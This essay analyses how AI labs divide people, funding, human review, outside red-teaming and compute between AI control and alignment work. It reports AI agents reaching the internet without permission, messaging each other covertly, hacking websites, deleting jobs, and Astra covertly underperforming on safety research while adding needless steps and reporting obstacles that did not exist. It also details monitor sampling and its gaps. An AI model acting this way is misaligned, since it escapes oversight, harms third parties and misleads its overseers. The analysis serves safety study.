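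How a lab organises its teams also affects how easily people move. A researcher at Google DeepMind, where control and alignment evaluations share a team, may be able to move between them without changing managers. At Anthropic, moving from character training to control means changing teams. OpenAI has brought its safety teams together under Mia Glaese, its former head of alignment, according to a Chinese-language report by 苗 (2026), *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住*. That gives one executive the authority to move people, but moving an engineer to theoretical work doesn't give them a theorist's skills.

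### Where control finds its people

None of these sources records what control researchers did before, so we can't say what share came from alignment. There is indirect evidence for each of the likely backgrounds, and it suggests that the mix differs between parts of the work.

The July 2026 post counts roughly 100 people working on control, 60 of whom appear only in its wider count, which adds independents, fellowship participants and university groups. For alignment, the wider count adds 120 of 300 (illustration). If that is right, control depends more than alignment does on people at the edge of the field, many of them new, who have not yet given up an established alignment career. But the figures are round guesses, and a small change to either would shrink the difference.

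Newcomers are plentiful. Research fellowships in AI safety were on course to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, more than three times the FTE count in the 2025 analysis. MATS (2026) reports about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 cohort, while a typical cohort has about 120 fellows. Control also has an advantage in attracting newcomers, even according to the July 2026 post, which favors alignment. Researchers agree more about which control projects are reasonable than about why a model would become misaligned, so it is easier to know where to start in control.

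The scarce researchers are those who can supervise newcomers. MATS needs about 100 mentors for its 120 fellows. John Teichman of MATS interviewed hiring managers and concluded that the lack of experienced researchers makes organisations extremely selective, because they need people who can work independently from the start. Research managers are especially hard to find, and progress in AI seems to be shifting demand further towards senior staff. A mentor who takes on a control project has less time for an alignment project, even if the fellows on both would be easy to replace.

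Control and alignment compete mainly for a fairly small group, the senior empirical researchers who could lead either kind of project. That group is much smaller than the 604 FTE in the 2025 analysis or Arb's 500 post-training staff. A switch by one of these researchers is also the most disruptive, because their juniors may lose their supervisor as well.

At this level labs recruit from each other. Andrea Vallone founded OpenAI's model policy research team and led work on how models should respond to users in emotional distress. The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team* reports that she now works at Anthropic under Jan Leike, who once led safety research at OpenAI. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from an Anthropic safety team as its head of preparedness, responsible for assessing and preparing for the risks its models pose. Tang (2026), in *OpenAI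 fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic*, reports that the job's base salary was up to $555,000.

Neither move was from alignment to control, but they show that senior people can change subject within safety and that labs pay a lot for them. A lab may gain from such a hire without the field gaining, because hiring a control lead from another lab's alignment team leaves the total number of experienced safety researchers unchanged. Training a fellow or hiring a security engineer from outside the field increases that number.

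The published growth figures can't show whether researchers have been switching from alignment to control. The 2025 analysis estimates that technical FTE grow by 21% a year. As an illustration, that would mean about 127 more people in the following year, over ten times the number it lists under "AI control", so control could grow quickly without taking anyone from alignment. However, the analysis assigns each organisation its 2025 size for every year since its founding. Google DeepMind, for example, is counted as having 30 safety FTE as far back as 2010. The growth rate therefore reflects the founding of new organisations and misses hiring or movement within existing ones, where a switch from alignment to control would show up.

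### What grants reveal

The division is even harder to work out from public information about funding. The UK AI Security Institute runs a research fund called the Alignment Project, to which OpenAI has committed $7.5 million. Arb Research lists the fund under control, despite its name. Dividing the money between control and alignment would require reading the individual grants, and many would fit both.

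Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety and probably provides well over half of its philanthropic money. Arb's review, which Coefficient Giving also paid for, lists it as a funder of character training, methods for removing dangerous knowledge from models, and research on emergent misalignment, in which narrow training leads to broader bad behaviour. The review gives an amount only for the emergent misalignment research, more than $1 million, and that research serves both control and alignment.

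By contrast, Arb names only AI companies as funders of runtime safeguards and of work on monitoring models' written reasoning. These companies pay for a good deal of the practical work on control, and a philanthropist can't redirect their budgets. If Coefficient Giving moved a grant from character training to an independent control group, the labs' own monitoring teams would stay the same size.

Fellowship money is easier to measure, but it is still hard to divide between control and alignment. More than 80% of MATS fellows receive an extension of 6 to 12 months, with a stipend of $7,680 a month and $8,000 a month for compute. As an illustration, if 96 fellows from a cohort of 120 used the full allowance, the extensions would cost between $9 million and $18 million, which is more than OpenAI's commitment to the Alignment Project. The actual cost is probably lower, since fellows in policy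 need little compute. The share that goes to control depends on which projects the mentors offer and which ones the fellows pick.

The limit is also sometimes grantmakers' time rather than money. Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, estimates that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants, and that together they distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Jake Mendel, who works on technical grants at Coefficient Giving, says that when the funder isn't doing something, it is often because it lacks the capacity to think about it. A control proposal may therefore go unfunded because nobody had time to assess it, rather than because an alignment proposal was preferred.

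## Human review, red-teaming and outside assessment

AI control researchers at Anthropic manually review about 50 trajectories from the company's own agents each week, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the company's report of the same name. This makes human review one of the few parts of control where outsiders can estimate the hours involved.

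### From a flag to a decision

Anthropic's automated monitors scan samples of internal traffic after the fact, and a second automated stage filters out false alarms. A researcher then reads what is left and has to work out what task the agent had, what it was allowed to touch and whether the flagged step was an honest mistake. If the trajectory doesn't settle the question, someone has to investigate, perhaps by checking system logs or asking the employee who started the task. Any response, such as stopping the job, repairing the damage or changing the agent's permissions, comes last.

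After discovering that its models had reached the internet during cyber evaluations, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million old transcripts for similar cases. A simple scan for signs such as web addresses picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents Anthropic already knew about. People could not have done this filtering themselves. If they had spent half an hour on each of the 9.2 million transcripts, the review would have taken 4.6 million hours, or about 2,300 years of full-time work.

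Investigations are harder to automate. The commentary on the Risk Report describes a case in which an Anthropic agent on a sensitive computing cluster started several sub-agents, one of which deleted a large number of jobs. Nobody was monitoring those agents, and Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it can't confirm this without a monitoring record. More reviewers would not have helped much without that record.

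A large incident can also produce more material than investigators can read. Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in. They had six days on site over three visits. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described in their own report as having much worse judgment than human researchers. Greenblatt said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. Newer models may do better, but in August 2026 an investigator still had to check the agents' work.

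### How long 50 reviews take

The staff needed for fifty reviews a week depends on how long each review takes. If each takes between half an hour and four hours, for example, the total is 25 to 200 hours, or about 0.6 to 5 FTE with a 40-hour week. Five FTE is tiny compared with the whole field, but it is nearly half of the 11 FTE listed under "AI control" in the 2025 staff count.

An average may be misleading, because most flags are probably trivial and a few may take days. If, for example, 45 of the 50 flags took half an hour each and the other five took 20 hours each, the five hard cases would account for 100 of the 122.5 hours, or more than 80%. A lab that wants to save its researchers' time should find out how long the hardest cases take before it tries to speed up the easy ones.

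The figure of 50 is also becoming outdated, since the Risk Report covers events only up to July 15, as thezvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic has since extended this kind of monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Unless the filters have also improved, more trajectories now reach human reviewers.

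### Coverage and false alarms

The weekly hours of human review equal the number of trajectories the agents produce that week, multiplied by the share the monitors read, the share of those that reach a person, and the average time each review takes.

Suppose agents produce a million trajectories a week, monitors check half of them, and one in 10,000 of those checked goes to a person. People would then review 50 trajectories a week. The table shows the effect of changing each number, assuming that nearly all flags are false alarms and that newly monitored traffic produces flags at the same rate as traffic already monitored.

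| Scenario (illustration) | Reviews a week | Hours at 30 minutes each | Hours at 4 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of trajectories monitored | 50 | 25 | 200 |
| All trajectories monitored | 100 | 50 | 400 |
| All monitored, twice the false-alarm rate | 200 | 100 | 800 |
| The same, with twice as many trajectories | 400 | 200 | 1,600 |

The last figure is 40 full-time jobs. None of the changes behind it is extreme, since each one only doubles a number.

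Anthropic could monitor much more of its internal traffic. According to the commentary on the Risk Report, its monitors cover all of some kinds of traffic but only a fraction of a percent of others. Raising the sampling rate for some traffic from 0.2% to 10% would produce 50 times as many flags from it if the false-alarm rate stayed the same.

A lab can always hold the number of reviews at 50 by making the automated filter stricter, so 50 may reflect how much researchers have time to read more than how much suspicious activity there is. A stricter filter will also discard more real problems, unless it is better at telling them from false alarms. thezvi gives a reason to worry about unseen problems. In one Anthropic evaluation, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and three of the resulting incidents involved hacking real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI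 prompted it to review its past records. The failure happened before any reviewer was involved, so the remedy was wider coverage, which gives reviewers more to do.

### Replacing researchers with trained reviewers

An AI lab could employ trained staff to handle routine alerts, as banks and social media companies do, so that researchers don't have to do all of this work. These reviewers could follow written criteria, close the obvious false alarms and pass on the difficult cases.

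Handing the easy cases to trained reviewers would cut researchers' caseload by more than it cut their hours. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 of the 50 weekly reviews take half an hour each and the other ten take four hours each. Researchers would spend 60 hours doing them all. If trained reviewers cleared the 40 easy cases, researchers would still spend 40 hours on the rest. They would have 80% fewer cases but only a third less work, and they would need some of the time saved to train the reviewers and check a sample of their decisions.

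Trained reviewers suit some subjects better than others. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's outside data-labelling contractors used its models without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology requests. The company later ran a classifier over the transcripts it had kept. According to the commentary, this flagged 62 transcripts that were not part of red-teaming, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. Judging whether a contractor was seeking help with a weapon takes knowledge of biology, and a control researcher has no special advantage there. But a reviewer checking whether a coding agent sabotaged an experiment has to understand the experiment, and is much more likely to be one of the empirical researchers whom alignment teams also want.

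Researchers who hand over the reading and never look at trajectories themselves may also know less about what agents do wrong, and some of those failures later become alignment tests.

OpenAI also spreads the work by having users review alerts from long-running internal sessions. A monitor can pause the agent and alert the user, who may let it continue if the alarm was false. The user knows what the agent was supposed to be doing and can often decide in a minute or two, but also wants the task finished and so has a reason to dismiss the alert. OpenAI tested the arrangement by replaying situations in which a model had earlier misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. The replay didn't measure how well busy users judge the alerts they receive.

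### Thirty minutes to clear an alert

OpenAI uses staff differently for its most serious alerts, which concern likely violations of a critical security boundary. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something concerning. The safety, security and research teams then have half an hour to clear the alert or pause the activity, which Fortune (2026) describes as the training run or evaluation itself.

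Half an hour is enough to dismiss an obvious mistake but too short for a four-hour investigation. The rule doesn't require one, because the teams have to pause whenever they are still unsure. If OpenAI has too few qualified people on call, it will pause more harmless research. Understaffing therefore hurts the research teams as well as the safety team, which gives research managers a reason to want enough reviewers.

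Responding to false alarms takes a modest number of staff hours. For illustration, if one person from each of the three teams spends the full 30 minutes, a false alarm takes an hour and a half of staff time, and ten a week would take 15 hours. Keeping people available takes more time. By a similar illustrative calculation, keeping one person at a desk around the clock requires at least 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks, and doing so for three teams requires at least 12.6. Paging people at home takes much less staff time, although whoever answers at 3 a.m. still has to know the workload well enough to judge it.

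Restarting training can also depend on human review. Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks after its own incidents. Most of this training has resumed, but some high-risk environments remain paused until someone can manually review the environments themselves, as well as anything an agent did in them.

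### Red-teaming by outsiders

Red-teaming takes fewer hours than routine review, but it needs people who can find problems that the lab's own engineers missed. In early 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee then did the same kind of three-week exercise at OpenAI, with similar results.

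The two exercises together took nine person-weeks, not counting preparation and writing, and found previously unknown weaknesses at two leading labs. That is a very good result for that much work. It suggests that labs had been running too few such exercises, and that a few more weeks of them would probably have been more valuable than most other uses of the same people's time.

But the results go out of date. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* notes that the exercise covered the system as it stood on July 21, and that OpenAI was already expanding it during the exercise. OpenAI says it has patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, and doing so would take more skilled time. As an illustration, if two people repeated the exercise every quarter, each lab would need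 24 person-weeks a year, or roughly half an FTE.

Outside testing also takes up the lab's own staff time. OpenAI provided escorts for the two researchers on site, gave them access to some of its technical staff and received a 61-page internal report that had to be read and acted on. The engineers who can best explain a monitoring system are usually the ones who would otherwise be improving it.

### OpenAI's four assessors

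On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations whose staff will work inside the company or with its internal models: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (which studies model behaviour) and Goodfire (an interpretability company). ITPro reports that OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which include independent assessment of its safety controls.

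Apollo's assessment is the easiest to measure. It is sending six people for four months, or 24 person-months. That equals two people working for a year. OpenAI's terms, which thezvi quotes at length, set out four claims for Apollo to examine:

- training did not give models an incentive to subvert oversight;
- strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring out such behaviour;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
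- the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

The first two claims are about alignment and the last is about safeguards. The third is evidence about alignment, but it depends on safeguards having recorded any attempts. Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on the rest, so the same six people will work in both fields.

| Assessment | What it examines | What it mainly tests | Announced time |
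|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | The four claims about subversion | Both | Six people for four months |
| METR, first assessment | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Alignment, though it may reveal cases the monitors missed | – |
| METR, second assessment | OpenAI's monitoring system | Safeguards | Scope not yet agreed |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Alignment | Six weeks, with a planned follow-on of about eight |
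| Goodfire | Model internals during training | Mainly alignment | – |

The work agreed so far leans towards alignment. Only METR's second assessment is devoted to safeguards, and OpenAI and METR have yet to settle what it will cover. Control and alignment compete for outside assessors as well as lab staff, because an assessor who spends the winter studying a training run cannot also red-team a monitor. OpenAI chose this mix while it was relying heavily on security and monitoring, which is a reason to settle the scope of METR's second assessment soon.

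Several critics think the assessors will have too little access to do the job well. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". But UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, and that talking to employees helps evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that embedded assessments have no agreed standards yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

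The restrictions also waste skilled time that could go to control or alignment work. An employee could answer some questions with a quick search of old messages, while an assessor may have to request a document or an interview. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, described outside auditors negotiating with the company over small improvements in access.

### Competing demands on the assessors

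How much Apollo is giving up depends on its current size, for which no reliable public figure was found. Six people would be, for example, 30% of a staff of 20, 15% of 40 or 10% of 60. At any of those sizes, the loss would noticeably affect other projects, especially if the six are among Apollo's most experienced evaluators. The same people also have regular work. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists 2026 evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Meta's Muse Spark, both of which examined whether the model would scheme or commit sabotage.

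METR splits its effort among even more subjects. In its November 2025 progress report, METR (2025) listed capabilities, risk assessment and monitoring as its main areas of work and said it planned to start on safety cases for alignment in 2026. Since then it has evaluated new models before release, reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports, investigated the Hugging Face incident and given evidence to the US Senate.

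METR is probably short of experienced staff rather than money. According to the progress report, each of the three areas could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026. By August, METR had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, more than four times the $15 million total for the three areas, though some of the money may be for later years. It can now afford to hire, but new employees can't immediately lead an investigation inside a lab, so for the next year or so, adding a monitoring assessment will often mean postponing other work.

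Other labs are likely to want the same assessors. Anthropic pledged before OpenAI did to admit embedded evaluators with employee-level access. As an illustration, if five labs each wanted an assessment the size of Apollo's every year, the work would take 120 person-months a year, or ten people full time. Redwood Research had ten staff in total in the 2025 count.

### Audits required by law

Legislation will add to this demand. Illinois passed the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028 and, unlike voluntary pilots, must be done every year even when assessors have other priorities.

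The audits may not need many AI researchers. An accounting or security firm can check whether a company followed its written procedures, kept the required records and responded to incidents on time. It would need AI specialists for harder questions, such as whether a monitor would catch a model that was trying to evade it. If auditors only check procedures, the law could bring new people into safety work and take few from control or alignment, but if they also test the safeguards, they will be trying to hire the same people as METR and Apollo.

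thezvi complains that none of OpenAI's four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. A compliance auditor would have to do that work separately. The labs and their regulators have until 2028 to train auditors, and experienced evaluators who spend part of 2027 teaching them will have less time that year for assessments.

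## Compute for monitoring and compute for alignment experiments

Monitoring uses compute for as long as the monitored agents run. If a lab's coding agents do twice as much work next month, the monitors have about twice as much to read and use roughly twice the compute, even if nobody has started a new safety project. Researchers choose whether to run an alignment experiment, and it uses compute only until it ends. The lab can also postpone it without leaving any agent unmonitored.

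Most of the compute for an experiment goes to repeated training and testing. Jagadeesh and colleagues' study of beneficial traits needed at least five training runs, plus evaluations of the resulting models. A hypothetical study comparing six datasets on two sizes of model, with three repeats of each, would need 36 training runs. The data can be tiny, as in Anthropic's advice dataset, but researchers still have to train and test a model for every version. Some of those models have to be frontier models, because a result on a small one may not hold for the models a lab worries about.

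Alignment also has some recurring compute needs. OpenAI now applies its main alignment techniques at more stages of reinforcement learning for its most capable models, so it repeats this training with every new model. Tests also become outdated. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, explains that a test environment that looked realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. But alignment needs this compute mainly when there is a new model, while monitoring uses compute every hour that agents are working.

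### OpenAI's 20% estimate

In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference being monitored. Inference means running a model to produce output, as opposed to training it. OpenAI said the overhead varies substantially between training and evaluation workloads, but gave no range.

At that point the rule covered all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and any other use of Astra with tools. Reinforcement learning matters here because a model produces a lot of output while practising its tasks. Diario TI reports that by late October monitoring also covered most workloads of models that OpenAI considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, and some customer use. The monitored share has therefore probably grown since OpenAI made its estimate.

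The 20% figure is easy to misread. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación*, an article from a Spanish technology site, explains that it is not a share of OpenAI's processors, budget or researchers, but the article's headline refers to AI companies devoting 20% of their resources to alignment problems. Calculating a total from the overhead also requires knowing how much inference the company monitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI did not say what share of its total compute that is.

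The calculation itself is simple:

monitoring compute = overhead × monitored share × total inference

Total inference here excludes compute used by the monitors. Suppose a lab monitors 30% of its inference. For every 100 units of inference, monitoring takes 0.20 × 0.30 × 100 = 6 units. If the lab has only 100 units for agents and monitors together, the agents can use about 94 of them. Monitoring 60% of inference would take 12 units per 100, and the lab would have to halve the overhead from 0.20 to 0.10 to get back to 6.

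Six units could be a large or small amount, depending on the lab's alignment research budget. The table compares 6 units with four assumed budgets.

| Alignment research budget per 100 units of inference (illustration) | Monitoring bill as a multiple of that budget | Growth in the budget if half the monitoring bill went to alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 300% |
| 2 | 3 | 150% |
| 6 | 1 | 50% |
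| 20 | 0.3 | 15% |

If monitoring needed less compute and the freed compute went to alignment, it could transform alignment research with a budget of 1 or 2 units but would make little difference with a budget of 20. Outsiders would need to know how much compute a real lab now uses to tell which row is closest to it.

The 6 units also include some compute that helps alignment research. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI tracks how often its misalignment monitors flag something, and uses this to study how training produces bad behaviour. Records of real use can also correct misleading tests. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about what a test was measuring respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests, a difference that more testing alone would not have revealed.

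However, control also uses compute that the formula leaves out. The teams of models that continuously test OpenAI's containment need their own compute for inference, and the company's description of the 20% mentions only monitoring.

### Cheap filters and random samples

The easiest way to reduce the compute used for monitoring is to avoid having a large model read everything. OpenAI does the first sorting with probes, which need little compute. NDTV Profit reports that the company sends the reviewing model what the probes flag, plus a random 5% of the rest.

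For illustration, suppose that having a large model review all activity would add 60% to the compute used by the monitored work. The probes add 1% and flag a tenth of the activity. The large model then reviews that 10% and a random twentieth of the other 90%, or 14.5% of all activity. The overhead falls from 60% to 1% + (14.5% × 60%), which is 9.7%. The random sample accounts for 2.7 points of that, so dropping it would cut the remaining overhead by more than a quarter.

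The random 5% sample is worth keeping because it lets a lab find out what its probes miss, and it can reveal a common failure before anyone would otherwise have noticed it. Diario TI says OpenAI is still evaluating whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. But the sample is a poor defence against rare events, and a single event may be what a control team fears most. If the probes miss one dangerous act, the sample has a one-in-twenty chance of including it. If they miss 14 separate acts of the same kind, the chance of including at least one is about even, and it takes 45 to reach 90%.

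OpenAI sends frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal coding traffic straight to the reviewing model, without the probes it uses elsewhere to save compute. This may be one reason the overhead varies so much.

A lab can also save compute by using a smaller model as the reviewer. According to Diario TI, monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases in OpenAI's tests than monitors based on the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna. Part of the gap was due to OpenAI tuning the monitoring prompt for Sol, so a prompt written for a smaller model might narrow it. OpenAI published no detection rates, so it is impossible to calculate how much detection a lab would lose for each unit of compute saved.

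Checking an agent more often gives earlier warning but can use more compute, because each check may have to reread some of the same material. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes for its frontier training and internal coding traffic. It runs this monitoring alongside the training, so training does not have to wait for each investigation to finish.

Alignment researchers also use filters that need little compute. LASER, a method described on OpenAI's alignment research blog, combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to choose the data most worth using in a safety evaluation. Improving such filters could save compute in both control and alignment research.

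### The 2023 superalignment pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to steer and control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the effort 20% of the compute it had already secured, a figure that often appears in arguments about safety compute.

The team lasted less than a year. About half a dozen people familiar with its work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never fulfilled the commitment. Leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for graphics processors, even though the team's total compute never came close to the promised level. One source said the shortage kept the team from more ambitious research, according to Quartz's summary of Fortune's reporting. A later New Yorker investigation, as relayed by Tech Brew, put the team's share of compute at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest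 hardware.

Most of this comes from unnamed sources, but Leike complained publicly when he resigned that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI later said the pledge had always covered safety work across the company. That is hard to reconcile with the announcement, which promised the compute to the new team's effort. But if the pledge did cover all safety work, figures for one team can't show whether OpenAI kept the pledge.

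The pledge covered 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which is a fixed amount. If the company's compute has grown tenfold since then, for example, that amount would be only 2% of what it has today. The 2026 overhead is a ratio applied to whatever OpenAI monitors, so the compute used for monitoring grows as the agents do more work. The pledge was also for research, most of which had yet to be designed, while the overhead is for running a system already in operation. Adding the two figures together, or treating the overhead as fulfilment of the pledge, would give a badly mistaken picture of how much compute alignment researchers have.

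OpenAI turned down the team's requests long before it expanded its monitoring in 2026, so the team can't have lost out to monitoring on today's scale. Critics at the time accused the company of putting product launches ahead of safety.

### Whether one budget can pay for the other

According to The Next Web, an OpenAI spokesperson said the monitoring cost reflects internal research and that the company will not pass it on to customers. This doesn't show which of OpenAI's teams gives up compute.

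Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute, 8 of which go to alignment research, and it now needs 6 for monitoring. If every use shrinks in proportion, alignment loses about half a unit, and doubling the monitors' efficiency would return only about a quarter of a unit to it. If all 6 units come out of the safety budget, alignment has 2 left. A research director who wants to protect alignment should therefore care more about which budget the monitoring compute comes from than about how efficient the monitors are.

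The fairest arrangement is to take the compute for monitoring from the budget of the team whose work needs it. A team that wants to train a more capable coding agent, for example, creates the risk, and it would have a reason to help make the monitors use less compute. But it would also have a reason to press for weaker monitoring, so someone else should set the standard. Monitoring customers' use is a separate matter, because a company can cover that cost from what customers pay.

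Monitoring and alignment experiments can only partly share hardware. Probes have to run alongside the model they watch because they examine its internal activity at every token, but a reviewing model can run elsewhere. Alignment experiments often have to train a model, which takes far more memory and communication between chips than running one. OpenAI is developing its own chip, Jalapeño, and Friar (2026) argues in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* that hardware designed for the company's workloads is faster and more efficient. If a lab buys chips that are good at running models but poor at training them, compute saved on monitoring will be of little use for training experiments, though it could still run evaluations.

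The age of the chips also matters, as the report about the Superalignment team's hardware suggests. Old processors can run a small monitor or train a small test model, but they may be impractical for frontier-scale experiments. Two teams with the same number of chips can therefore have very different capacity for research if one team's chips are older.

Monitors need enough compute to deliver alerts promptly during the busiest hour of the day, so some of it may be idle at night. Evaluations and small training runs can often wait until then. A lab could lend the idle compute to alignment researchers without weakening its safeguards, as long as it could return the compute to monitoring immediately.

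Permanent savings in monitoring compute are less likely to reach alignment by default. If monitoring comes out of each training run's compute budget, the savings return to the team running it, which may train for longer. If the lab has a single safety budget, the savings can go to alignment. In either case, product teams will compete for any spare compute. OpenAI says it is continuing to "invest aggressively" in alignment research but gives no compute figure.

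Monitoring is also better protected from cuts than most experiments. OpenAI's rules require monitoring for the covered workloads, whereas an experiment on character training needs a manager's approval. The company has recently given some alignment evaluations similar protection by holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until it has more evidence of alignment. Exploratory research, which may produce nothing that a particular release needs, remains easier to cut.

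### Turning researcher time into compute

AI agents are changing how much compute a researcher needs. At the start of 2026, OpenAI's median researcher used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day, valued at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers. A researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 a day.

As an illustration, a MATS fellow's $8,000 monthly compute allowance would last about 13 days at the median rate and just over one day at the higher rate. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its prices, but an independent researcher working the same way has to pay those prices or find a sponsor.

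The more work agents can do, the more a lab can make up for a shortage of researchers by using more compute. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that OpenAI aims to have a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. If such systems work, control and alignment would compete less for people who can write experimental code and more for processors to run agents on. The senior researchers who decide what is worth testing and whether to believe the results would remain scarce for longer.

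ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* quotes OpenAI as cautioning that research has many potential bottlenecks, so progress probably won't keep pace with agent use. A researcher who spends ten times as much on agents may get far less than ten times as many useful results.

Agents that do alignment research also need monitoring. If monitoring added 20% to the cost of their work, for example, an alignment project with $12,000 to spend on agents could buy only $10,000 of work, and the other $2,000 would go to monitoring. Cheaper tokens do not remove this cost. ITPro cites an index in which prices fell from more than $2 per million tokens in June to 99 cents in early September. If researchers respond by running twice as many agents for the same money, there would be twice as much work to monitor.

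### Whether control gains more from AI agents

Research agents plausibly help control more than alignment, because agents do best when they can tell whether they have succeeded. A red-teaming agent can tell whether it got past a safeguard, and an engineer can score a new monitor on recorded incidents. Much of the rest of control work is security engineering, and OpenAI expects models to drive most security work soon, including defence against other models. Alignment researchers have no such score for whether a model's values will hold in untested situations. OpenAI accepts that nobody can test a model in every possible environment, and calls its evaluations proxies.

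The difference is smaller than this argument implies, because agents can already do a lot of alignment work. OpenAI uses them to search for situations that bring out misaligned behaviour, and language models generated the conversations in its study of beneficial traits. An agent could also run most of the 36 training comparisons in the earlier example while the researcher worked on something else. Deciding what the results imply about untested situations is the hard part, and a control researcher has a similar problem when a red team fails to beat a safeguard.

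Recent evidence also suggests that agents can be worse at safety research than at other work. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's results on matched coding tasks framed as either safety or capabilities research. Astra completed about 16% of the hidden grading items under the capabilities framing and about 10% under the safety framing, while GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. OpenAI's researchers had first noticed the problem in their own work, where Astra added needless steps, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. OpenAI's monitors did not flag this behavior as misalignment.

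The test does not separate control tasks from alignment tasks. But several commenters, including an OpenAI employee and the head of Apollo Research, thought the cause was safety training that had generalized to research resembling forbidden activity. Another commenter, who looked at Astra's open refusals, saw reluctance to help with red-teaming tasks that look dangerous on the surface. If they are right, this hinders control research more than alignment research, because red-teaming is central to control. It would also hinder work with deliberately misaligned test models, which both fields use.

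OpenAI found that the gap shrank substantially only when it excluded every case where Astra's reasoning contained even brief ethical doubt. This fits the commenters' explanation, and OpenAI's Marcus Williams says the company has no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. The underperformance wastes compute whatever its cause. As an illustration, if completed items rose in proportion to compute, which is a generous assumption, Astra would need 60% more compute to complete as many items under the safety framing. Worse, a red-teaming agent that underperforms without saying so makes a safeguard look stronger than it is. thezvi describes a project on evaluating sabotage that was stuck for days with Astra and then went quickly with another model. Switching models is a reasonable remedy for now, though it gives up some of the newest model's ability.

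The strongest reason to expect control to gain more from agents is that many control projects need less training compute. Suppose agents let a team run three projects in the time one used to take. Suppose also that, besides the compute for the agents, a control project needs $50,000 of compute to test a monitor and an alignment project needs $500,000, mostly for training runs. A team with $500,000 could go from one control project to three but could still run only one alignment project. With $1.5 million, it could triple either. At a lab that keeps its alignment researchers short of compute, agents will mostly help them write code faster for experiments that then wait for processors.

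## Lab priority, engineering queues and release schedules

A safety project with enough researchers and compute can still stall because it needs engineering time or a schedule change from the rest of the lab. A monitor can't be used until infrastructure engineers connect it to the training system. Fixing an alignment problem may take another two months of training, and someone has to agree to postpone the launch. Lab priority also affects the conditions a model must meet before staff can use it and before it is released to customers.

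The best-documented case is OpenAI between July and November 2026.

### From the Hugging Face incident to the August pause

The Hugging Face incident was partly a failure of management attention. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw signs in late May that agents were leaving messages and reaching the internet without permission. On July 5, after agents had overloaded an internal software service, the security team opened an investigation. The leaders of that response didn't know that agents were using the service to communicate. Staff repaired the service, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed. By July 8 the agents were back online, and within days they were inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI began stopping the evaluations on July 19.

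OpenAI could probably have stopped them two weeks earlier if the people in charge had known what their colleagues had seen. It has since been writing clearer rules about which teams must respond to a warning, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

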